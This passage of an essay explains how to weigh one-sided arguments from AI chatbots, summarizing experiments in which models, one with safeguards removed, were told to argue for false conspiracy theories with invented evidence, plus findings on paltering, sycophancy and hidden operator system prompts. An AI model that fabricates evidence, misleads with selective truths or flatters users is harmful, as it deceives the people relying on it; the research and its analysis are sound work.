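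Reviewers may do better if they can see the search as well. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets and had an AI auditor read the full record of each, including the code and intermediate results. The auditor rejected a little over half the runs in which the agent was told to look for support, compared with just over a fifth of the others. But among the analyses that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis still depended on the instructions. The gap between the most sceptical instructions and the most confirmation-seeking ones ranged from 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

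A source with a large stock of arguments can also look balanced. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyzes how a persuader should report data when the listener cannot tell how much it has. Its best strategy is roughly to pick the conclusion it wants and release a large body of data with the mix one would expect if that conclusion were true. In the box example, it might report six signs for box B and four for box A. This looks like an honest sample, with a ratio of 2.25 at face value. But an arguer with thirty signs could assemble it more than 99% of the time wherever the diamond was, so it provides almost no evidence of the diamond's location. Making some concessions to the other side is therefore weak evidence that a source is reporting fairly.

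### When the listener does not know the size of the stock

People discount selected evidence too little even when they know exactly how much the source had to choose from. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this with 414 students. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. A sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show a few of those balls to a receiver. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red, and the sender earned more the higher that probability was. The sender could not fake a ball, and both players knew how many balls the sender had.

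When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives. When the sender had fifty balls and could show one, the average after an A fell to 64%. But a yellow urn will produce at least one A in fifty draws 99.5% of the time, so an A from a sender who always shows the best ball should leave the receiver's estimate at 50%.

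The students were not quite as wrong as that suggests, because not all senders were so ruthless. A minority showed their best balls when the urn was red but refrained when it was yellow, although this cost them money. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. Given how senders actually behaved, the right answer was about 55%, according to the study's regressions. Evidence from a source with such scruples is more informative, but a listener who sees a single A cannot tell whether it came from such a source.

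Letting senders show more balls helped only when the stock was small. Farina and colleagues measured how strongly an ideal receiver's guesses would have correlated with the true colour. With ten balls, the correlation rose from 0.43 when senders could show one to 0.82 when they could show three. With fifty balls, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.39.

Outside a laboratory, the listener rarely knows the size of the stock, and this hurts honest sources too. Suppose the arguer with the boxes reports only four favourable signs, and the listener thinks it equally likely that she had four signs or ten. Her report is worth 5.1 if she had four and 0.44 if she had ten. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a ratio of 0.87, so the listener should become slightly less confident in H. An arguer who had only four signs, all favourable, loses the benefit of a strong case because she cannot prove there were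 no others.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei study this difficulty in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026). In their model, a sender runs one experiment in public, may then run more in secret, and chooses which secret results to publish. The sender cannot invent results, and only the sender knows how many extra experiments it could run. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved. Merck, for instance, delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

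A sender's ability to hide results does no harm if the listener knows the maximum number of extra experiments the sender can run. If the maximum is three, the sender can run three pointless experiments and publish all the results, so the listener knows that no result is hidden. This fails when the listener is unsure of the maximum, because a sender who publishes three results might have been able to run five.

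This example adapts one from Dai and colleagues to a drug. A doctor prescribes the drug widely if the chance that it works is above two thirds, sparingly if the chance is from one third to two thirds, and never if it is lower. A public trial brings the chance to exactly one third, so the doctor should prescribe it sparingly. But half of all companies could also run a decisive second trial in secret, and would publish it only if the drug worked. The company publishes nothing further. The probability of this silence is one half if the drug works and one if it does not, so the odds that it works fall from 1:2 to 1:4, or 20%, and the doctor stops prescribing it. Even a company that could not have afforded a second trial loses its sales.

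Dai and colleagues prove that this kind of uncertainty can leave the sender worse off than if it could commit to running no secret experiments. This happens when the listener considers many different maximums reasonably likely and the sender could still gain by revealing more after its best public experiment. If the listener is almost sure of the maximum, the loss can almost disappear. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) reaches a more favourable result for a similar sender, but Dai and colleagues attribute this to a looser rule about beliefs, which lets the listener keep doubting something the sender has just proved. In their own model, a sender can always avoid suspicion by running a public experiment that settles the question.

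A chatbot's user usually has no maximum to go by, because the system could always have run another search or written another draft. If the question is about data, though, the user can estimate what else the source could have reported. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for this, the *m-value*. Several AI agents with different starting beliefs analyse the same data and record every model they fit, and reviewers remove the ones with major errors. The m-value of a reported result is the probability that an analysis drawn from the remainder would be at least as extreme. (The usual version doubles the smaller tail, as a two-sided significance test does.)

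For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive, and 71% were negative. Miao and colleagues then examined results that human research teams had published from the same data. Among the statistically significant ones, 40% were in the most extreme 5% of the range. One had a test statistic of −12.2, which would normally look overwhelming, but its m-value was 0.03. A weakness of the method is that the agents, their instructions and the reviewers all affect which analyses are included in the comparison. Rebuilding the comparison with a different company's model gave similar m-values, which is somewhat reassuring.

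### When a favourable argument lowers belief

In the last row of the table, true signs in favour of H made H less likely. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. A juror who hears a prosecutor call a single witness with circumstantial evidence may come to think the defendant is innocent, because the prosecutor would have called a better witness if they had one. In Barnett and colleagues' game with five hidden sticks, the six-inch stick had this effect on one group of participants.

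Only a nine-inch stick helps the contestant arguing for "longer". With every length equally likely, as before, the chance of an average above five inches starts at 47%. It falls to 20% if the contestant's longest stick is seven inches, barely changes, to 46%, if it is eight, and rises to 69% if it is nine. A judge who didn't think about who had picked the stick would take an eight-inch one for strong support.

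Barnett and colleagues explain the effect with a model in which the listener imagines what the speaker would have shown in different circumstances. One number represents how determined the listener thinks the speaker is to persuade. When it is zero, the listener takes each stick at face value. As it rises, longer and longer sticks start to count against the speaker's side.

A rival explanation that doesn't involve the speaker is that people have a minimum acceptable strength in mind and lower their belief whenever an argument falls short of it. Both models can produce the drop in belief after a six-inch stick, and both fitted the data reasonably well. On a standard measure where lower is better, the version of the speaker model that used each participant's expectations scored −16.4 and the minimum-strength model scored −13.3, with standard errors above 9 on each score. The better evidence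 for the speaker model is that the drop appeared only among people who expected contestants to show their best stick, which the minimum-strength model does not predict. Barnett and colleagues note that these people may also have differed in attention or motivation, because their expectations were not randomly assigned.

The two models also give different advice. A fixed standard for the number of favourable signs can be right for one stock of signs and badly wrong for another. Suppose an arguer reports every favourable sign she has. Her report is neutral at five signs if she started with ten, but at fifteen if she started with thirty. Ten favourable signs should therefore convince the listener if she started with ten, and count heavily against H if she started with thirty.

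People do not seem to follow either rule consistently when they read ordinary arguments. In an experiment on a railway project in *The paradox of argument strength*, readers who saw one strong argument for the project rated it 3.75 on average, while those who also saw three weak ones rated it 3.47. In another experiment in the same work, the weak arguments instead added to the effect of the strong one. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues, where more claims persuaded people more, fit the second pattern better.

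A listener can safely draw a conclusion from a weak case only if they know which side the source is really on. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that an arguer working for the owner of box A could give absurd reasons for thinking the diamond is in box B, such as the turquoise elephants painted on it, and so convince the listener that it is in box A. Barnett and colleagues mention a milder version, in which speakers hold back their strongest evidence to look neutral.

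Selection also matters less to a listener who already knows the subject well. Someone who has followed a dispute for years probably knows the best points on both sides, so an opponent's one-sided list gives them no reason to suspect that there are further points in their own favour. A newcomer who reads the same list doesn't know what it leaves out. Any fact on the list that is new to the experienced listener should count against their view. Yudkowsky writes that "a blue stamp on box B is still evidence" and warns against using "that argument was filtered" to dismiss any evidence one dislikes.

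## Estimating how convincing a case for the false side would be

A listener who finds no flaw in a case for H still doesn't know how often they would miss the flaws if H were false. The survival ratio depends on that frequency, and ordinary reading doesn't reveal it because readers aren't told afterwards which cases were for false claims. Researchers can measure it by telling AI systems to defend false claims and counting how many people accept them. The results come from other people and other subjects, so they give the listener only a first estimate, which the listener can correct by testing themselves.

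### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four such studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Those who answered between 25 and 75 then discussed the theory by text with an AI system, typically for five to ten minutes, and rated their confidence again. The researchers randomly told the system to argue for or against the theory, and in every study except the third they allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a system arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

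Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in Study 2, and its safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting a theory. Study 4 used four newer models, three of which are in the table.

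| Model | How often it made the case for a theory when told to | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (Study 1) | 97% | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o (Study 2) | 97% | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate (Study 3) | 85% | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 97% | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
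| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 88% | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 94% | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Gemini 3 Pro had a larger effect when it argued against the theories, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had larger effects when they argued for them, so arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage among the newer models. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, argued for a theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. These refusals may be evidence of how a source picks its side, but they don't show how convincing a false case is once a source agrees to make it.

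One participant in Study 2 began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and supported it with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims, brought it down to 10%.

### Misleading people with true statements

In Study 2, 23% of the checkable claims that GPT-4o made in support of a theory were false, compared with 4.5% of those it made against one. In Study 1, the rates were 27% and 12%. Participants therefore heard many more false claims when GPT-4o defended a theory, yet it moved them just as far as when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a statement that merely looks like a fact can be as persuasive as a real one.

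Other experiments fit this explanation. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the instructions for an AI system that argued against conspiracy theories. The only change that clearly altered the system's effect was forbidding it to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Even halving the length of its replies made no clear difference. Persuasion may not take much evidence, though. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. The system still lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the event by 7 points more than an unrelated chat did, partly by urging people to be cautious while so little was known.

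In Study 3 of the main series, GPT-4o was under a *truth constraint*, an instruction or trained disposition that limits a source to accurate claims. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one worked about as well as before. Some of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not make the case for the theory. It often started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in these conversations. When the model did make the case, it still had 64% of its effect in Study 2.

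Banning falsehoods therefore left most of the persuasive effect in place. Misleading someone with true statements is called *paltering*. Someone arguing that the Moon landings were fake can truthfully say that the astronauts' photographs show a black sky with no stars, and leave out that the exposures were too short to record any. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief rose by 10.7 points in these conversations in Study 1, 11.5 in Study 2 and 5.1 in Study 3. These increases are close to the averages for all pro-theory conversations, and even in Study 1 the increase was only about a fifth smaller than the average. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with a little more truth in them.

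Models that are free to lie seldom rely on paltering alone. In the 3,563 conversations Jones and colleagues analysed, persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones only 1.4% of the time. Paltering can be harder to catch than lying because a fact-checker may find nothing to correct.

### What a change of mind is worth as evidence

Suppose a conversation has moved a listener about 13 points towards the AI's side, and that shift is their only evidence. In Studies 1 and 2, the average shift was about that size whether the AI was defending a theory or attacking it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and perhaps a little below it, because small shifts were more common when the AI argued for the theory. The listener should return to roughly their original level of belief.

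Very large shifts were more informative. In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the conversations against a theory and 7% of those for one. If we treat "against" as the true side, the ratio is 16/7, or about 2.3. A listener who thought a claim 20% likely before such a conversation would be justified in raising that to 36%, but the conversation will have left them at 60% or higher.

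Even that 2.3 is uncertain. Costello and colleagues looked for the pattern only after seeing the data, although it appeared again in Study 4. If the two groups in Study 1 were the same size, sampling error alone gives the ratio a range of about 1.6 to 3.3. The scale may also explain part of the gap. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but cannot rise by 40, and the reverse is true of someone who starts at 35. The average starting point was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

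A more basic problem is that almost all the theories were false, so the experiment can't separate an advantage for the truth from an advantage for arguing *against* something. People may find it easier to drop a suspicion completely than to become certain of it. Testing that would require many true conspiracy theories.

It would help if false cases felt weaker, but the reported results conflict on whether they do. Participants in Study 1 rated the strength of arguments for the theories at 4.11 out of 5 and arguments against them at 3.84, and Study 2 found a similar gap. In a pooled analysis of all four studies, limited to conversations in which the AI argued its assigned side, participants instead rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher when it argued against the theories.

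The pooled score combines argument strength with how informative, collaborative and impartial the AI seemed. That doesn't explain the reversal, because in Studies 1 and 2 the pro-theory AI scored higher on three of those four measures and about the same on the fourth. For the average to reverse, the AI arguing the other side would have to score higher in Studies 3 and 4 by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. That is possible, and so is a sign error somewhere. Costello and colleagues repeat the first result in their discussion but do not mention the reversal. For now, the feeling that an argument is strong should not count for or against its conclusion.

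The two sides differed more in what people were willing to say in public. Participants in Study 4 wrote a mock social media post before the conversation and another after it. Conversations against a theory raised the share of people who would post against it by 22 percentage points. With the three models that usually followed instructions, conversations for a theory raised the share who would post in its favour by only 4 to 9 points. Someone who finds an argument convincing but wouldn't repeat it under their own name may have noticed a weakness they can't put into words. But they may only have noticed that the claim is disreputable, as some true claims are.

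### Experiments with an answer key

Other researchers have used questions with known answers and assigned the AI to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. An early example is *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), in which deceptive explanations made people 14 percentage points less accurate about news headlines than they were with no explanation. To estimate a survival ratio, we also need to know how persuasive the same source is when it argues for the truth.

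Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human paid for succeeding, chatted with them and argued for an answer the researchers had assigned.

Quiz takers ended up with Claude's answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, which is a ratio of 1.9. This looks like a survival ratio, but people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. That is a ratio of 2.4 with no argument at all. A better measure counts only the people who would otherwise have disagreed with Claude. Of every 100 quiz takers, 29.8 would have been wrong on their own, and Claude's true cases reduced that to 17.6, so it won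 over 41% of them. Its false cases reduced the number who were right from 70.2 to 55.1, so it won over 22% of those. The ratio happens to be 1.9 again. (The calculation assumes that Claude did not put anybody off an answer by arguing for it.)

The table gives the same measure for the other persuaders in this work and for two further experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge difficult claims about COVID-19. In one part of the experiment, GPT-4o argued for an answer picked at random, and the judge could question it over three rounds. The last three rows come from 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, which Jones and colleagues pooled from their four experiments.

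| Persuader | Won over when the persuader's answer was true | Won over when it was false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | 41% | 22% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek v3 (Liu and colleagues) | 34% | 23% | 1.4 |
| Paid humans (Liu and colleagues) | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 75% | 51% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (Jones and colleagues) | 81% | 71% | 1.1 |
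| The same, listeners 50% confident (estimate) | 83% | 82% | 1.0 |
| The same, listeners 90% confident (estimate) | 77% | 60% | 1.3 |

For a listener without special expertise, a survival ratio between 1 and 2 seems reasonable as a first guess, though being persuaded by an argument is not quite the same as finding no flaw in it. A ratio of 1.5 would raise a belief from 20% to 27%.

The last two rows show how much the ratio depends on what the listener already knows. Jones and colleagues estimate that participants who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% confidence, they were harder to talk into a wrong answer, mostly because participants who were confident and correct were harder to persuade than those who were unsure. Since people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, the ratio is likely to be close to 1 in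 the cases where they want help.

Whether the AI agrees with the listener also matters. The table's GPT-4o figures are for judges who initially disagreed with it. When GPT-4o argued for a judge's own first answer, the judge kept that answer 90% of the time if it was right and 81% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.1.

Human persuaders won over fewer people than Claude did, but their successes were better evidence that a claim was true. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in their last experiment. People succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap between true and false answers was larger for people than for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits dkl9's argument that someone with ordinary resources often cannot build a convincing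 case for a false claim, since a language model has more resources.

Models were still more convincing when arguing for the truth, partly because they sometimes conceded when assigned a wrong answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, they conceded in 8% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where their answer was right. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. Models that follow instructions more faithfully could bring the ratio closer to 1, while models that refuse as often as GPT-5.2 did would move it further from 1.

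### Asking for the strongest case on the other side

These figures are averages over other people. To find out how convincing the opposing side would be to them, a listener who has just read an unrefuted argument for H can open a new conversation, ask for the strongest argument *against* H, and examine it for as long and as carefully as the first.

The conversation should be new because a model that knows the listener's view can adapt to it. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models used more flattery when they agreed with a participant and more mathematics and appeals to authority when they disagreed. Flattery in the opening message was the only tactic in those experiments that predicted success. Both requests should use the same wording and reveal no preference.

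Scott Alexander's reading of Velikovsky's rivals, which he recounts on Slate Star Codex, worked similarly, because at most one of a set of incompatible theories can be true. The smallest such set is H and not-H. If a listener can't refute the case for either, they have failed to refute a case for a false claim, even though they don't know which case it was.

Write *t* for the probability that a case for the true side survives the listener's scrutiny, and *f* for the probability that a case for the false side does. Assume that the model argues equally well for both sides and that the listener judges each case independently. If H is true, both cases survive with probability *t* × *f*. If H is false, the probability is *f* × *t*, which is the same number. A tie therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, however good or bad the listener is at spotting flaws. If only the case for H survives,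 the ratio is

*t*(1 − *f*) / *f*(1 − *t*).

The lay listener and the expert in the earlier examples both started with a belief of 20%. For the lay listener, *t* was 0.95 and *f* was 0.90, which gives a ratio of 2.1. For the expert, *f* was 0.30, which gives a ratio of 44.

| | Lay listener | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in H after an unrefuted case for H alone | 21% | 44% |
| Chance that the test ends in a tie | 86% | 32% |
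| Belief in H after a tie | 20% | 20% |
| Belief in H if only the case for H survives | 35% | 92% |
| Belief in H if only the case against H survives | 11% | 0.6% |

A tie returns the listener to their prior. It does not mean that H is 50% likely, though two equally good cases can easily give that impression. A tie cancels only what the arguments themselves contributed. If the chatbot had chosen to argue for H in answer to an open question, that choice would still count, and a side ratio of 4 would still put the listener at 50%.

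The case for the false side can be obviously weaker than the case for the true one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT explain both why a claim was true and why it was false, and showed readers both explanations side by side. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that it has more than 13 moons. In explaining why this was false, ChatGPT counted proposed future missions as visits and argued that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13.

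When ChatGPT's answer was wrong, readers who saw only its explanation for that answer judged 35% of the claims correctly, compared with 49% for readers who had no help. Readers who saw both sides were significantly less likely to follow a wrong explanation. But overall they were no more accurate than readers who had the relevant Wikipedia passages, so the test is not a substitute for looking things up.

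Costello and colleagues also provide some evidence that a second conversation can separate true from false when the first does not. In Study 1, after the AI had argued for a theory, a fresh copy of GPT-4o went through the transcript and rebutted its false claims. This left belief 5.8 points below where it had started. The comparison was not neutral, because participants knew by then that the first AI might have misled them, and the second AI had the last word. But having the last word cannot be the whole explanation, because in Study 4 the researchers ran the same kind of correction after conversations against a theory, and the original effect persisted.

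The test can go wrong if the model argues one side less well than it could. A company's policies or the popularity of H might lead a model to write a weak case against H whether or not H is true. Suppose the lay listener finds a flaw in 60% of its cases against H when they are false and 50% when they are true. If only the case for H survives, the ratio is then 1.3 instead of 2.1. A refusal, a string of disclaimers or a much shorter answer on one side is a sign that this may have happened. Asking a different company's model for the weaker case is an easy precaution.

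The listener may also put more effort into testing one side than the other. Someone who already likes H will read the case against it looking for mistakes, and will probably find one, since most long cases contain a few. Participants in the first two conspiracy studies saw the AI as more collaborative when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI arguing for the theory was affirming their judgement. One remedy is to read the case against H first next time. Another is to have a friend choose the topic and remove any sign of which side the listener is expected to prefer.

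A single test gives the listener only one observation, and if both cases survive, the listener still can't tell which was false. To estimate *f* properly, the listener needs questions whose answers can be looked up afterwards. A friend could choose twenty such questions and toss a coin for each to decide which answer the model should defend. The listener decides whether each case holds up before checking the answers. If nine out of ten false cases survive, the listener's survival ratio on questions like these is probably no higher than about 1.1.

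Finding out the right answers is essential. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had four conversations with an AI advisor and learned the right answer after each one. In the fifth conversation, the advisor persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right before and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, participants didn't learn the answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. Such a record also applies only to similar questions.

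## Finding out why the source argued this side

Lay listeners miss the flaws in so many arguments for false claims that they learn little from failing to find one. Most of what they can learn comes from the source's choice of side. For the lay listener who asked a chatbot an open question, that choice multiplied the odds by an assumed 4, while the unrefuted argument multiplied them by only 1.06. To estimate the first number for a real source, the listener has to work out why the source took this side, and whether it would have taken the other side if that side had been true.

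In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky contrasts a hired arguer, who writes the conclusion before looking for reasons, with a curious inquirer, who works out what the signs on both boxes imply before writing that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond. Both may mention the same blue stamp. But if the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number, while the arguer would have found other reasons for the same conclusion.

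Suppose each of nine signs points to the right box 60% of the time, and the inquirer argues for whichever box has more signs in its favour. She will argue for the right box 73% of the time, which gives her a side ratio of about 2.75. The hired arguer's side ratio is 1 if the bidding was unrelated to what was in the boxes. Yudkowsky allows that the two might be related, because owners may bid more when they think there is a better case for their box. If the diamond's owner wins the auction 60% of the time, the arguer's side ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, even if the arguer knows nothing about diamonds, because the bidding reflects what the owners know.

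### What can decide an AI system's side

An AI system may argue for H because the user asked it to, because the company running the service told it to, because it guessed the user would like to hear H, or because its own assessment favours H. Only the last reason depends directly on whether H is true.

The easiest reason to recognise is the user's own request, since the user typed it. If a model will write a case for anything, a case it writes on request has a side ratio of 1. Arguments that other people pass on are harder to judge. A chatbot's answer pasted into a group chat often arrives without the question, and the person who pasted it may have asked three times and kept the answer they liked.

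Companies that build products on a language model usually give it standing instructions, called a *system prompt*, which users don't normally see. In their conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues used system prompts to tell the model which side to argue. In most of the studies, the prompt also told it to argue as a confident expert and to persist if the conversation drifted. Participants in Study 1 rated how biased the AI seemed on a scale from −2 to 2. The average was 0.14 when it argued for a theory and 0.19 when it argued against one, both near the middle of the scale, even though the model had been told to take one side.

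A listener who cannot see a chatbot's instructions can still allow for them. Suppose that, without instructions about which side to take, the chatbot argues for H 80% of the time if H is true and 20% of the time if H is false. The listener suspects that the company running the service may have told it to argue for H whether or not H is true. The table starts from a 20% belief in H.

| Chance that the operator ordered the chatbot to argue for H | Side ratio when it argues for H | Belief in H afterwards |
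|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 46% |
| 20% | 2.3 | 37% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |

Even a modest suspicion that the chatbot was told to support H removes much of the argument's weight. If the chance of such orders is 20%, the chance that the chatbot argues for H rises from 80% to 84% when H is true, but from 20% to 36% when H is false, so the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.3. The suspicion doesn't weaken an argument *against* H, because a chatbot with orders to support H would not have made one. When the assistant on a mattress company's website recommends a competitor's mattress, the recommendation keeps its ratio of 4.

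The same arithmetic applies to a model that sides with the user whatever the truth, a tendency AI researchers call *sycophancy*. How often this happens depends on the model and the kind of question. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which the user repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation. The models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, depending on the model, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

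These rates limit how much a model's agreement should count under such pressure. A model can affirm at most 100% of true statements, so the ratio is at most 1/0.123, or about 8, for the most compliant of the seven and at most 1,250 for the firmest. On a disputed question, the model's own assessment is less certain, so the user's opinion probably has more influence, which would lower the limit.

Older measurements of sycophancy are a poor guide to current models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By September 2026, models' tendency to abandon correct answers when a user challenges them had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, but their tendency to give more praise to whatever the user prefers had grown stronger. Someone who wants an honest opinion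 of a business plan is therefore better off not revealing that it is theirs or that they like it.

### Calculating the ratio from refusals

A request for a one-sided case can still produce evidence if the model sometimes declines. In the conspiracy experiments, the theory the model was told to argue for was nearly always false. An automated evaluator judged from the model's first substantive reply whether it had tried to argue for the theory. GPT-5.2 tried in 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and refused outright in 15.6%.

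To calculate the side ratio, we also need the rate at which a model argues for a *true* claim when told to. In the first three studies, when GPT-4o was told to argue against the theories, which was nearly always the true side, it did so in 98% to 99.5% of conversations. If we assume 99% for every model, GPT-5.2's side ratio is 0.99/0.214 = 4.6. The table compares GPT-5.2 with the other models, again for a listener who starts at 20%. "Declines" includes arguing the opposite.

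| Model | Argued for the false side when told to | Side ratio | Belief in H if it argues for H | Belief in H if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4.6 | 54% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 85% | 1.16 | 23% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 1.13 | 22% | 2% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 1.05 | 21% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1.02 | 20% | 8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to argue for the claims it was given more often than the other models did, so its agreement was almost no evidence that a claim was true. A model's agreement to argue for a claim can support that claim only if the model refuses to argue for some false ones. The side ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of false claims the model will defend, so a ratio of 20 would require it to refuse at least 95% of them. A model that refused that many would be less useful to somebody preparing for a debate, who wants the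 best case for a position they may not hold.

Refusals look like much stronger evidence than compliance, but their estimated strength depends heavily on the assumption that models decline only 1% of requests to argue for true claims. If GPT-5.2 declined 5% of them, a refusal would lower belief in the claim to 1.6% instead of 0.3%, while the effect of compliance would hardly change.

A more serious problem is that the experiment cannot show why GPT-5.2 declined. It may have declined because it recognised that the theories were false, or because it avoids arguing for conspiracy theories in general. In the second case, it would also have refused to argue that the White House was covering up its part in the Watergate break-in, which was true. The experiments included too few true theories to tell these explanations apart. Suppose GPT-5.2 would argue for a true conspiracy theory only 40% of the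 time. Its side ratio then falls to 1.9, so its agreement to argue for a theory raises belief in that theory from 20% to 32%, and a refusal lowers it only to 16%.

The ratio also depends on how the request is worded. The prompt allowed GPT-5.2 to make up evidence, which may have provoked refusals. A user who asks only for the strongest case for H, perhaps for a class exercise, may be refused less often, and the ratio would then be closer to 1. If the eight groups in Study 4 were about the same size, the 21.4% comes from roughly 160 conversations, and with sampling error GPT-5.2's ratio could be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.6.

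All these models have had successors, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in them. Queen and Zou found that 44% of the findings they retested had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. A listener can measure the current rate by asking a model to argue for the wrong answer to twenty settled questions and for the right answer to twenty others, then counting how often it declines. The questions should resemble the one the listener cares about, since a model may decline to argue for wrong answers about vaccines more often than about ancient history.

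### How to ask

It is usually easier to let the model choose which side to argue. The user can ask "How likely is it that H is true?" instead of "Why is H true?", which chooses the side for the model. The user should also leave out their own opinion and anything that hints at it, such as the article that convinced them.

People often reveal which side they lean towards without noticing, so it helps to ask the model twice, in separate new conversations. The user writes as somebody who leans towards H in one and against it in the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is the kind that agrees with the user on this subject, and that otherwise it follows its own assessment, which is right 80% of the time.

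In a single conversation with a user who seems to favour H, this model argues for H 90% of the time if H is true and 60% of the time if it is false. The side ratio is 1.5, enough to raise a belief of 20% to 27%. If the model also supports H in a second conversation, with a user who seems to oppose it, it can't have been following the user. The model supports H in both conversations 40% of the time if H is true and 10% of the time if it is false, so the ratio is back to 4 and the listener's belief rises from 20% to 50%. If the model agrees with the user each time, the ratio is 1 and its answers give the listener no evidence about H. These figures assume that the model behaves consistently. If its verdict also changes between identically worded conversations, the listener should ask several times before drawing any conclusion from a switch.

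New conversations keep the first answer from influencing the second, and they avoid the pressure that builds when a user keeps pushing the same point. If the service remembers earlier chats, the user would need to turn that feature off.

The user should also get the verdict before asking for any argument, and the model should do as much research and reasoning as it can before giving that verdict. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's inquirer, who writes the conclusion last, because the order on the page matters only in that it shows what determined the conclusion. The user should not request a case for H and then ask whether H is true, because the model may just keep arguing the side it was already on. A model is also a poor judge of a case it has just written, because models tend to favour their own work when they act as judges. Queen and Zou found that this tendency had also strengthened.

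A verdict with a probability is more useful than a bare yes or no. If a source is well calibrated, so that its 85% predictions come true 85% of the time, a listener with no other information can adopt its number. But a listener who already has an opinion must avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they reached 85% after reading the standard studies, and the source's 85% is based on those same studies, they should stay at 85%. Treating the source's verdict as new evidence with odds of 85 to 15 would take them to 97%.

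Asking in both framings does not reveal an operator's instructions, because every new conversation with the same product has the same system prompt. A chatbot told to support H will support it in both framings and so pass the test. The listener can consider who would profit from the answer, and put the question to a different company's model through a different service. If the two models agree, a hidden instruction is less likely, though both may have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

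### Taking the source's word for it

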